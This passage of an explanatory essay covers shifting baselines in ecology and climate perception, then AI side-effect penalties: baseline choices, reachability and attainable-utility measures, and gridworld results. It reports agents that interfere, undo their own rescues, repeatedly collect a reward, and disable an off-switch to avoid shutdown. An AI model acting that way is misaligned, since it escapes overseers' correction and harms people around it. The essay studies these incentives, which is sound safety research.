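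Researchers sometimes supply the explanation themselves. *Do artisanal fishers perceive declining migratory shorebird populations?*, another Brazilian study, found that perceptions of environmental damage varied with age. It suggests this may be due to a lack of scientific knowledge and poor communication between generations. That is plausible, but a difference in answers isn't enough to establish its cause.

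People can also know the same facts and judge them differently. *Fishers' Perceptions of Fishing Dynamics and Socio-environmental Threats in Coastal Protected Areas* warns against treating differences in perception as differences in ecological knowledge, because a perception includes a person's evaluation of what they have seen. Two fishers may agree that the catch has halved, but one may call the fishery ruined while the other says it still pays the bills.

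A single round of interviews can't separate the effects of age from the effects of when people were born. If 60-year-olds are gloomier than 30-year-olds, they may have seen a better sea, or people may simply get gloomier as they age. Researchers could interview the same people again twenty or thirty years later. If the younger group still used the sea of their youth as the standard, that would support Pauly's account. A cheaper test is to ask about a species whose numbers are known to have stayed the same. If older people report that this species has declined too, their answers about other species deserve less trust.

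Alleway and colleagues conclude that ecosystems and people's perceptions of them clearly change over time, but that researchers lack empirical evidence on why whole groups' baselines shift and why the shifts can go unnoticed. They also cite research in which shifting baseline syndrome had little or no influence on how people perceived environmental change. The syndrome's strength may vary a lot from place to place, and researchers have not worked out why.

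### Getting used to the weather

Generational amnesia takes decades because younger people have to replace older ones. Reactions to weather can show whether people's sense of normal can shift faster than that. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written by 12.8 million users between March 2014 and November 2016. They used the number of posts about weather in each county each week as a measure of how remarkable people found the temperature.

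Moore and colleagues used the average temperature in 1981–1990 as a fixed reference for each county and week of the year. Some places and seasons had warmed since then, while others had warmed little or cooled, so they could compare reactions to the same departure from the reference in places where it was new and places where it had happened for years. They adjusted for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users, and fixed differences between counties, years and regional seasons.

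Unusual cold in cold weather, and unusual heat in hot and humid weather, led to more posts. The effect faded quickly with repetition. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference led to extra posts at first, but no longer did in a county that had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. Reactions to heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise and depended on limiting the sample to humid weeks.

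From the cold-weather results, Moore and colleagues derived a formula for the baseline that people seem to use:

B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here B(y) is the temperature that people treat as normal in year y, T(y−k) is the temperature k years earlier, and the weights w add up to 1. Temperatures from two to four years earlier get the most weight. This is a moving baseline, like the thirty-year averages that weather services use, but it shifts much faster.

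Under the formula, if the temperature rises by a constant amount r each year, the gap between this year and the baseline is r times the average age of the remembered years. That age lies between 2 and 8 years, so the gap never grows. With warming of 0.05 °C a year, people would always feel that the weather was between 0.1 °C and 0.4 °C warmer than normal, even after eighty years, when the actual rise would be 4 °C. Someone who remembered the plot in the same way would put the loss in year thirty at between 0.2 m and 0.8 m, although the neighbour has taken 3 m and the stream 1 m.

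Real weather also varies from year to year, which can completely hide such a small gap. Moore and colleagues applied the formula to 40 climate simulations of the twenty-first century under high emissions. On average, 26% of the years were cooler than people would have expected, even though the country was warming throughout.

People apparently had not adapted to unusual temperatures when they stopped mentioning them. Moore and colleagues used software to score how positive or negative the words were in posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of repeated exposure.

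This is good evidence that people stop finding a change remarkable within a few years, but weaker evidence that they forget what came before. Someone who lives beside a new motorway may stop talking about the noise and still remember how quiet the street used to be. We can't tell that person from one with personal amnesia by their Twitter posts. Moore and colleagues also point out that news coverage could influence what people comment on, and that the study covers only average temperatures. Floods, droughts and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

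### Gradual trends and yes-or-no events

Keeping better records won't be enough if people overlook gradual change even with the whole record in front of them. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the form of the record matters. In the first experiment, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake used for skating. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. There were 18 pairs of graphs, and both graphs in each pair had the same correlation with time, so their trends were equally strong statistically.

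Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. In a second experiment, participants reported whether they saw a point where the data departed sharply from the usual pattern. A third experiment repeated the first with data from five real lakes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Saw temperatures | Saw whether the lake froze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional town, average impact rating | 766 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
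| Fictional town, share who saw a sudden shift | 392 | 56% | 73% |
| Real lakes, average impact rating | 235 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

The difference in the first row is 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the freezing data would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The result held in a repeat with 440 people and in a version that drew a trend line through the temperatures. The people who saw temperatures still noticed the change, since their average rating was above the middle of the scale.

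Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data creates an illusion of a sudden shift. They generated all the graphs for the fictional town from steady trends, yet most people reported a jump. In both groups, those who reported a jump gave higher impact ratings.

They also built a statistical model that calculates, for every year, the probability that the data before and after it came from different distributions. With temperatures, the model can treat a slight rise as ordinary scatter from winter to winter. Yes-or-no data has no separate measure of scatter, because the probability of freezing also determines how much the results vary. The model therefore tends to put the change at a few particular dates. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model considers only where a single jump occurred, so an observer who also considered a steady trend might not be fooled.

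A simpler explanation for part of the result is that people who rate the freezing graph as more serious may be responding to a consequence that the temperature graph leaves out. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), the published version of the study, describes the two kinds of data as reflecting equivalent trends. They are equivalent in correlation, but not necessarily in what they mean for the town. Liu and colleagues made the chance of freezing change in a straight line, passing through 50% at the midpoint. For a correlation of 0.47, which one of their example pairs has, the chance has to fall from about 91% to about 9%, so the lake goes from freezing nearly every winter to hardly ever freezing. The matching temperature graph shows a rise of about 1.6 standard deviations, but not how that rise affects skating.

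Liu and colleagues also chose the five real lakes with the strongest trends in freezing, which may favour the freezing graphs over the temperature graphs.

Even so, a yes-or-no event seems to make a gradual loss easier to notice, whether through an illusion or by showing what the loss means. The idea for the study came from a real lake. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the project, one of the researchers searched newspaper archives in Princeton, New Jersey, and talked to long-term residents. She found that skating on the lake had declined sharply over a century and that people felt this as a loss. Residents may remember the end of a winter tradition better than a temperature rise of a few degrees.

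The experiments can't confirm that people lose sight of the original state, because the participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting. Liu and colleagues leave open whether people would also get used to a lake that no longer freezes.

### Does forgetting lead to weaker protection?

Pauly worried that scientists with a shifted baseline would set the wrong targets. For that to happen, people's idea of normal has to change, the new idea has to affect what they ask for, and their demands have to affect the rules. Most of the research covers only the first step. Moore and colleagues looked briefly at the second and found that belief in climate change across US counties was related to how unusual recent temperatures were by the fast-moving baseline, even after controlling for total warming since the 1980s. They call this an initial result and say that the connection to support for climate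 policy needs more research.

Official baselines are often recent. In the Oceana interview, Pauly objects that the United States usually bases its targets for rebuilding fish stocks on the 1980s, when large foreign fleets had already overexploited them. The environmental writer George Monbiot makes the same complaint about the North Sea, where he says the baseline is 1970, after more than a century of mechanised fishing. But officials may know that the stocks used to be larger and still choose 1970 because usable data begins around then. Pauly's own reconstruction of world catches begins in 1950, for practical reasons, and he says that any such choice is arbitrary.

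Better evidence comes from cases where researchers recovered an older baseline and policy then changed. Alleway and colleagues list several. People had largely forgotten that Australia's southern coast once had extensive oyster reefs. Historical research on their loss helped justify public spending on restoration, with more than 40 projects planned across five states by 2023. Scientists estimated snapper harvests in eastern Australia for up to 60 years before the start date of the official stock assessment, and managers moved the start of their model back. Estimates of Baltic Sea cod stocks before the Second World War gave managers new reference points.

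Supplying the missing history changed decisions in these cases, which suggests that its absence had mattered. But Alleway and colleagues chose them as examples of success, and they also say that few disciplines have widely adopted information from the past. Nobody has compared these cases with similar fisheries where researchers recovered the history but decisions did not change.

Decline can also continue when everyone remembers the original state. On Sainte-Marie, where almost all fishers knew that fish had become scarcer, 84% of the men blamed local fishing, and many mentioned the growing number of people competing for the catch. A fisher there may want fewer boats on the water but have no reason to be the only one who stays at home, so telling fishers about the past would not solve their problem.

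Prices of fishing trips in the Florida Keys are similarly hard to interpret. Customers paid about as much as before, even though the fish they caught were much smaller. Perhaps they no longer knew what a good catch looked like, or they were mainly paying for a day at sea.

A shifted baseline can even turn people against a species' recovery. Alleway and colleagues note that when a species returns after a long absence, people sometimes see it as invasive or overabundant because they take the years without it as normal. People can also make the opposite mistake. Shocked by recent damage, they may try to restore an untouched wilderness that never existed, although humans had lived in and looked after many of these places for thousands of years. Colonial governments used the idea of pristine land to justify taking it from Indigenous people, whom they portrayed as lazy or destructive. Recovering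 an older baseline therefore requires finding out who lived in a place and what they did there, as well as how many fish there were.

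## What do AI side-effect penalties compare the world with?

The baselines in drug trials and fisheries help people measure a loss. AI researchers also use baselines to train agents, so the choice of baseline affects what the agent does. An agent that loses points for every departure from some past state has a reason to keep the world in that state, even when people are changing it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a score that its designer defines. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The score doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot learns to walk straight through it. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task doesn't require. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything else in the room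 that the robot should leave alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) therefore discusses ways to discourage large effects in general, and identifies defining a baseline as one of the challenges.

### The penalised reward

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1))

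- s_t is the state of the world at step t, and a_t is the action the agent takes in it
- r(s_t, a_t) is the ordinary reward for the task
- s_(t+1) is the state that follows the action
- s′_(t+1) is the baseline state for the same moment
- d is the deviation measure, a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline state
- β is the weight of the penalty

Suppose the detour round the vase takes time that loses the robot 2 points, and breaking the vase makes d equal to 0.5 for one step. The penalty for breaking it is 0.5β, so the robot takes the detour if β is above 4. Now suppose the robot can also earn 50 points by making an omelette, and breaking the eggs adds another one-off 0.5. It makes the omelette as long as β is below 100. Any β between 4 and 100 therefore protects the vase and lets the robot cook, whereas a ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however many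 points it earned.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Victoria Krakovna suggested starting with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works only if the range of good weights is wide enough that the designer doesn't skip it.

An agent can stay close to the baseline and still perform badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this field as a reference point for measuring impact, rather than a value to judge performance by. For example, a robot that is supposed to cross a room has very little impact if it never leaves its charger, but it fails at its task.

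### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began, so s′_t = s_0 at every step. Two other baselines match the no-action cases in the hedge example. The initial inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since it began. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the environment would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action.

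The stepwise inaction baseline differs from the previous state whenever the world changes by itself. In year five of the hedge example, the neighbour takes 0.1 m and the stream takes 1 m. The previous state is the plot's width a year earlier, 19.6 m. The stepwise baseline is 18.6 m, the width the plot would have had if the neighbour had skipped that year's move.

Suppose someone fines the neighbour every year for each metre by which the plot falls short of the baseline. The fines over thirty years then depend heavily on which baseline applies:

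| Baseline | Baseline width in year five (m) | Shortfall in year five (m) | Sum of thirty yearly shortfalls (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | 20.0 | 1.5 | 72.5 |
| Initial inaction | 19.0 | 0.5 | 46.5 |
| Stepwise inaction | 18.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Previous state (for comparison) | 19.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the neighbour is fined once for each move, and the fines cover exactly the 3 m the neighbour took. Earlier losses still count after the baseline moves because the fines are a running total. With the initial inaction baseline, the neighbour is fined for the first move again every year the hedge stays where it is, thirty times in all.

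Neither version limits the total. Under the stepwise baseline, the fine for the next 10 cm is the same however much land the neighbour has already taken. If a strip is worth more to the neighbour than the fine for it, the neighbour will keep taking land.

The idea of comparing an AI's effects with inaction goes back to 2017, when Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein imagined a world in which nobody had ever switched the AI on. Most later work imagines an agent that is present but always takes a "no-op", an action that does nothing. These aren't quite the same, since a parked robot can still block a doorway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes this distinction, noting that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment.

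Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline depends on an assumption about what keeps the world in good order. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the world was already in order when the agent arrived. For the initial inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way would put the world in order, and for the stepwise baseline, that those processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. If people move their furniture to make room for a new robot's work, the new arrangement counts as the robot's impact from then on under the initial inaction baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, it soon becomes part of the world that the robot's effects are measured against.

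### Measuring the deviation

The experiments use three deviation measures, all based on what the agent could still do from the current state. R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the undiscounted version, R is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R also falls as the number of steps from x to y grows, so the agent is penalized even for reversible changes.

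- **Unreachability** is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t). It measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state.
- **Relative reachability** asks, for every possible state, how much harder it is to reach from the current state than from the baseline state, and averages the answers.
- **Attainable utility** replaces the states with a set of goals, and averages the change in how well the agent could achieve each of them.

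A robot is in a room with two vases, either of which it could break. The room has four possible states, and at the start the robot can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/2. After it breaks both, it can reach only the state it is in, and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases because the robot can't return to the start. This penalty therefore gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the second. Krakovna and colleagues call this problem magnitude insensitivity, and it comes from the deviation measure, whichever baseline the designer picks.

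Researchers can also choose whether to count only decreases or any change. A decrease-only penalty leaves the agent free to gain new options.

### Sushi and interference

Krakovna and colleagues built gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, to show what each baseline makes an agent do. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right each time the agent acts. A human at the end of the belt eats the sushi when it arrives. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there by going left and then down, which leaves the sushi alone, or by stepping into the sushi's square on the way, which pushes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

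With the starting-state baseline, the agent compares the present with a world that contains an uneaten dish of sushi. Once the human has eaten it, the agent can't reach any state with sushi in it, and relative reachability counts this as a loss. The penalty is the same as if the agent had destroyed the dish. The agent can avoid the penalty by pushing the dish off the belt, so that nobody eats it.

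This is interference, in which an agent keeps the world close to the baseline by stopping changes it did not cause. In the hedge example, a neighbour whose fine depends on the original width pays for the metre lost to the stream in each of the last twenty-six years, and could save money by diverting the stream. The owner might welcome this interference, unlike the hungry human, who would lose lunch.

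The initial inaction baseline instead compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The human would still have eaten the sushi, so leaving the dish alone incurs no penalty. The stepwise baseline gives the same result, because the belt would have kept moving if the agent had skipped its last action. Comparing with the previous state would fail here, because the dish was there one step ago and is now gone.

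### The vase and offsetting

In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode then continues until step 20. The designer wants the agent to rescue the vase and then stay put.

With the starting-state baseline, the agent keeps the vase safe, since the vase was whole at the start. The initial inaction baseline compares the world with one where nobody rescued the vase and it broke. The agent has already collected its 50 points, but is now penalized at every step because the vase is still whole. Suppose the penalty is 1 point a step and eighteen steps remain. If the agent keeps the vase safe, it loses 18 points and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks after four steps, it loses only 4 points and ends with 46.

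This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes effects of its own actions, wanted or unwanted, to return to the baseline. Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of lost options penalises the intact vase because of discounting. If the vase is already broken, the agent can reach the broken-vase states at once, but if it is whole, the agent needs a few steps to break it, so those states are slightly harder to reach after the rescue.

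The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo the rescue. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay off if the agent did nothing for one step, so the comparison world also contains an intact vase. The agent is penalized at most once for the rescue, in the same step in which it earns the reward, and can't reverse that penalty by undoing the rescue.

### Inaction rollouts

A comparison made right after each action misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. When it breaks later, the stepwise baseline also contains a broken vase, because doing nothing for that one step wouldn't have saved it.

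Researchers address this with inaction rollouts. After each action, the agent predicts two futures in which it does nothing further. One starts from the actual state, and the other from the state that would have followed if it had skipped the action. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every later step, with weights that shrink over time. For a state s_t, the rollout value is:

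RV(s_t) = (1 − γ) · [V(s_t) + γV(s_(t+1)) + γ²V(s_(t+2)) + …]

V is the quantity the deviation measure uses, such as the reachability of a particular state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The later states are the ones that follow if the agent does nothing. If γ is 0.9, the steps with a broken vase carry 81% of the total weight when the vase breaks after two steps, and about 12% when it breaks after twenty. Turner and colleagues use a simpler method that compares the futures at a single later step and ignores anything after it.

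### What the experiments found

In a 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated reward from each action in each state and updates it during training. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It moved at random at first, did so less often over the first 9,000 episodes, and always took the action with the highest estimated reward in the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs, each with a different random seed.

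For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best average score over the last 100 episodes. The agent never saw this score, which is 1 for the behaviour the designer wants and 0 for the unsafe behaviour. A reported score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight weights solved the problem.

A third world, Box, tested whether the penalties prevent side effects. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't move it again. The agent can avoid this by taking a slightly longer route and pushing the box to the right, where it remains movable.

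| World | Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | Unreachability | pass | pass | pass |
| Sushi | Relative reachability, attainable utility | interferes | pass | pass |
| Vase | Unreachability, discounted | pass | offsets | pass |
| Vase | Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | pass |
| Vase | Relative reachability, undiscounted and decrease-only | pass | pass | pass |
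| Vase | Relative reachability, all other versions | pass | offsets | pass |
| Vase | Attainable utility, decrease-only | pass | mixed | pass |
| Vase | Attainable utility, any change | pass | offsets | pass |
| Box | Unreachability | fails | fails | fails |
| Box | Relative reachability, attainable utility | pass | pass | pass |

The stepwise baseline passed every test except Box with unreachability, which every baseline failed. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so the penalties caused the failures in those two worlds.

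Unreachability passed Sushi with the starting-state baseline only because the belt moves regardless of the agent's actions. The agent can never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent does and has no influence on its behavior. In the mixed result, the attainable utility agent offset on some occasions and not on others, which Krakovna and colleagues thought was probably because the learning process had not settled.

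The undiscounted, decrease-only version of relative reachability passed all three worlds with the initial inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version doesn't penalize it, and the agent has no penalty to offset. But it doesn't penalize any other reversible change either. A household robot could empty every drawer onto the floor without penalty, as long as it could put everything back.

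### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli reached similar conclusions with their own method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). It builds the stepwise baseline into the reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / ΣQ_i(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect on side goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The numerator adds up how much the action changes Q_i, compared with doing nothing, across all the side goals. The denominator adds up what the agent could achieve on those goals after doing nothing, so a loss of a given size brings a larger penalty when that total is smaller. λ is the weight of the penalty.

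The side goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 but found that five were enough. They suggest this is because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. A broken machine, for example, disrupts many different plans for a factory.

Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time and tested each variant in five gridworlds. AUP with rollouts passed all five. The variant with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a human, which is interference, and the variant with an initial inaction baseline rescued a vase and put it back on the belt. This supports the analysis by Krakovna and colleagues, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the vase world comes from Krakovna and colleagues' paper.

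The two papers report different results on another test, in which an agent can disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. Turner and colleagues found that an agent using AUP with a starting-state baseline disabled the switch, while Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left it on with every penalty that used that baseline. The penalty weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 and report that the agent left the switch on only when λ was above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues searched a wide range of weights for the best one.

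The off-switch test also shows why Turner and colleagues count any change instead of only decreases. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps more options than one that accepts it, so a penalty that counts only decreases relative to inaction does not penalize it. In both papers, agents with this kind of penalty disabled the switch. However, counting any change also discourages agents from making improvements.

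Rollouts also matter here because the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing in the first, it can still disable the switch in the second, so a one-step comparison shows almost no difference between acting and waiting. With a side goal of staying switched on and the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is 1. It would be 250 if the agent compared staying on with being off.

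### From gridworlds to larger worlds

A single gridworld can show that a penalty creates a bad incentive, but a penalty that passes every test may still be unsafe, since another world may expose a problem nobody has thought of. Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding the failures they tested for as a bare minimum.

Small details of the worlds also affect the results. In Sushi, interfering takes no extra steps, and in Vase, moving doesn't reduce the reward, so even a slight side-effect penalty can tip the agent towards the bad behaviour. In the first version of Vase, the agent kept taking the vase off the belt and putting it back to collect the reward again. Krakovna told AXRP that she fixed this in a "hacky" way, by making a returned vase impossible to catch. She has since blamed the offsetting on the reward in that world, because the agent is rewarded once for rescuing the vase and not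 for keeping it whole.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) later changed Sushi so that the agent had to take a longer route to interfere by taking the sushi. They rewarded the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline, and in none with an initial inaction baseline, which excluded tasks that would have become impossible anyway. When they estimated future rewards with a neural network instead of an exact table, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

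The same paper formally defines interference. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it can do better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, when scored only on the reward or penalty for side effects. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method avoids this incentive in worlds without chance. The question is harder when chance is involved. For example, if a human has a 10% probability of coming in to eat the sushi, the agent should leave the dish for the human who comes, but shouldn't destroy it when nobody was going to come.

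Exact relative reachability is also hard to scale because it compares every state with every other, which takes about 10,000 comparisons for 100 states and 10^18 for a billion. Another limitation is that the 2018 agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

AUP needs less computation, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The paper compared AUP with a simple penalty on the difference between the current and initial states. In three tasks, the patterns stayed still unless the agent disturbed them. The simple penalty kept side effects low in these tasks, and lower than AUP did in two of them, though its agents earned less reward. In the fourth task, new cells appeared at random. Agents with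 the simple penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing, while AUP agents earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects.

This result fits the prediction that a starting-state baseline does badly when the world changes by itself. But it is limited evidence about the baseline, because the two penalties also measure deviation differently, and the agents were evaluated in the same worlds they had trained in.

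Turner and colleagues scored side effects against an initial inaction baseline, comparing the final pattern of cells with the pattern that would have existed if the world had evolved naturally from the start. This measured the total damage from a fixed starting point, although the agents had learned from a baseline that moved at every step.

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) adopts it for an agent that tries to foresee harm to its environment, on the grounds that each action should count only once and that doing nothing should incur no penalty. By 2020, Krakovna and her colleagues had changed their minds and recommended the initial inaction baseline, because the stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects and gives an agent no reason to undo harm it has already set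 in motion.

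## What does the stepwise inaction baseline miss?

The stepwise baseline moves after every action, so it may let gradual damage through, as a step limit does. This depends on how the designer uses the comparisons.

Suppose a wood has 100 trees, an agent fells one at each of 50 steps, and nothing else adds or removes trees. The deviation at each step is the number of trees missing compared with the baseline, divided by 100.

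| Tree felled | Deviation from stepwise baseline | Deviation from initial inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2nd | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3rd | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 50th | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Sum of all fifty | 0.50 | 12.75 |

The stepwise penalties add up to 0.50, which is the share of the wood that is gone. The initial inaction penalties add up to 12.75 because the agent is penalized for the first tree at all fifty steps, for the second at forty-nine, and so on.

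If the designer instead uses a step limit that stops the agent whenever the deviation exceeds 0.02, the agent is never stopped under the stepwise baseline, but is stopped at the third tree under the initial inaction baseline. Dividing by the number of trees in the stepwise baseline instead of by 100 would still let the agent cut fifty trees, because the fiftieth would be one of 51, a deviation of 0.0196. The stepwise baseline therefore misses gradual damage when used with a step limit, although a summed penalty with the same baseline still counts it.

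The initial inaction sum has a different flaw because it penalizes late damage too lightly. Suppose each tree earns the agent 1 point and the penalty weight β is 10. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty for a tree is always 0.1 points, so the agent fells one at every step. The initial inaction baseline would penalize the first tree by 5 points and the last by only 0.1. An agent that knows the episode ends at step 50 would wait until step 42 and then fell nine trees.

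The method Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 mostly avoids this, because it gives full weight to the final state and a weight of only 1 − γ to each earlier one. If γ is 0.99 and we ignore the discounting of later penalties, the total penalty for the fifty trees is 0.62, and the penalty for the first tree is only about 1.5 times the penalty for the last.

*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) goes further, with a penalty whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, explain that the penalty at each step measures the change in the agent's distance from the baseline. If we again ignore discounting, each tree adds 0.01 and the total is 0.50, even though the baseline is fixed. Replanting ten trees subtracts 0.10.

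### Harm already set in motion

Inaction rollouts help with delayed harm, but adding up the penalties doesn't, because only the rollouts penalize the agent for predicted harm when it takes the action that would cause it.

But once the agent has incurred the penalty for the predicted harm, it has no reason to prevent that harm. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), regards this as a fundamental problem with the stepwise baseline. In one of her examples, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues analyse, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it.

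Suppose the agent earns 10 points for reaching the shop, loses 1 point for the time it takes to close the door, and loses 4 points as the penalty for the broken vase. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, it loses the 4 points when it opens the door, whatever it does next. It ends with 6 points if it leaves the door open and 5 if it closes it, so it leaves the door open. With the initial inaction baseline, the agent loses the 4 points only if the vase breaks. It still ends with 6 points if it leaves the door open, but it gets 9 if it closes it, so it closes the door.

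A stepwise penalty that counts any change can make this worse. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so an agent that closes the door may be penalized a second time for saving the vase.

The red-light example has the same structure. A car has to drive along a straight road, where a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving if the agent does nothing. The rollout predicts the collision when the car sets off, and the agent is penalized for it then. After that, running the light adds no further penalty, and the agent would probably be penalized for braking, because braking changes the default outcome. The initial inaction baseline compares the collision with a world in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

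Closing the door, braking, and putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are all forms of offsetting. Vika distinguishes desirable from undesirable offsetting by the purpose of the task. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects that aren't necessary for the task. Saving the vase is the task itself, so the agent shouldn't put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting.

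In the comments on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the agent also needs to know that killing a pedestrian is bad and scaring a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure is meant to rank the two, and can penalize the death more because it removes more options. The baseline is meant to give the agent a reason to undo delayed effects of either kind. That seems right about the baseline, but the deviation measure may not rank effects correctly. Alexander Turner, a co-inventor of AUP, pointed out in the same discussion that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect what the agent can achieve, so AUP wouldn't count it.

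Rollouts can also make an agent too cautious. If the penalty for the broken vase were 12 points instead of 4, the agent would never leave the house, because the penalty for opening the door would exceed the reward for going to the shop. Yet it could go out, close the door and break nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the rollout has the agent do nothing after take-off and so leaves out how the agent plans to land.

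They suggest that the rollout follow a different policy, such as the agent's own. An agent that plans to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it. However, if the agent replans at every step, it may drop that plan once it is outside, because closing the door loses it a point and the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize leaving the door open.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

An inaction baseline also works badly when the agent is doing something it can't safely stop. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing at any point, the car crashes. The agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Rollouts don't help, because the car crashes in both predicted futures.

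The initial inaction baseline avoids this problem if the car was parked when the agent began. Lindner and colleagues point out that it does not avoid the problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

Researchers disagree about what the baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Krakovna and colleagues think it should be what happens by default, even if that is bad, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. A default baseline makes sense for a cleaning robot that someone might never have bought, but less sense for an agent that is already driving a car, since we would normally hold a driver responsible for a crash that happened because they stopped steering.

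The obvious repair is to replace inaction with a better default. On the winding road, the default could be to follow the road. In the comparison world, the car then stays intact and the cup stays full, so the spilled coffee counts as a side effect. But a policy that only follows the road would also drive through the red light. To fix that, the designer has to add the traffic rules, and the default starts to become a description of how the agent ought to behave, which side-effect penalties were meant to spare designers from writing.

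Lindner and colleagues say that experts could design a safe default by hand, but that this takes time and isn't always possible. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to serve as the default at each step. Such a policy could capture what normally happens without anyone listing the rules, but someone would still have to choose what to train it on and check that it is safe. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of default policy to future work.

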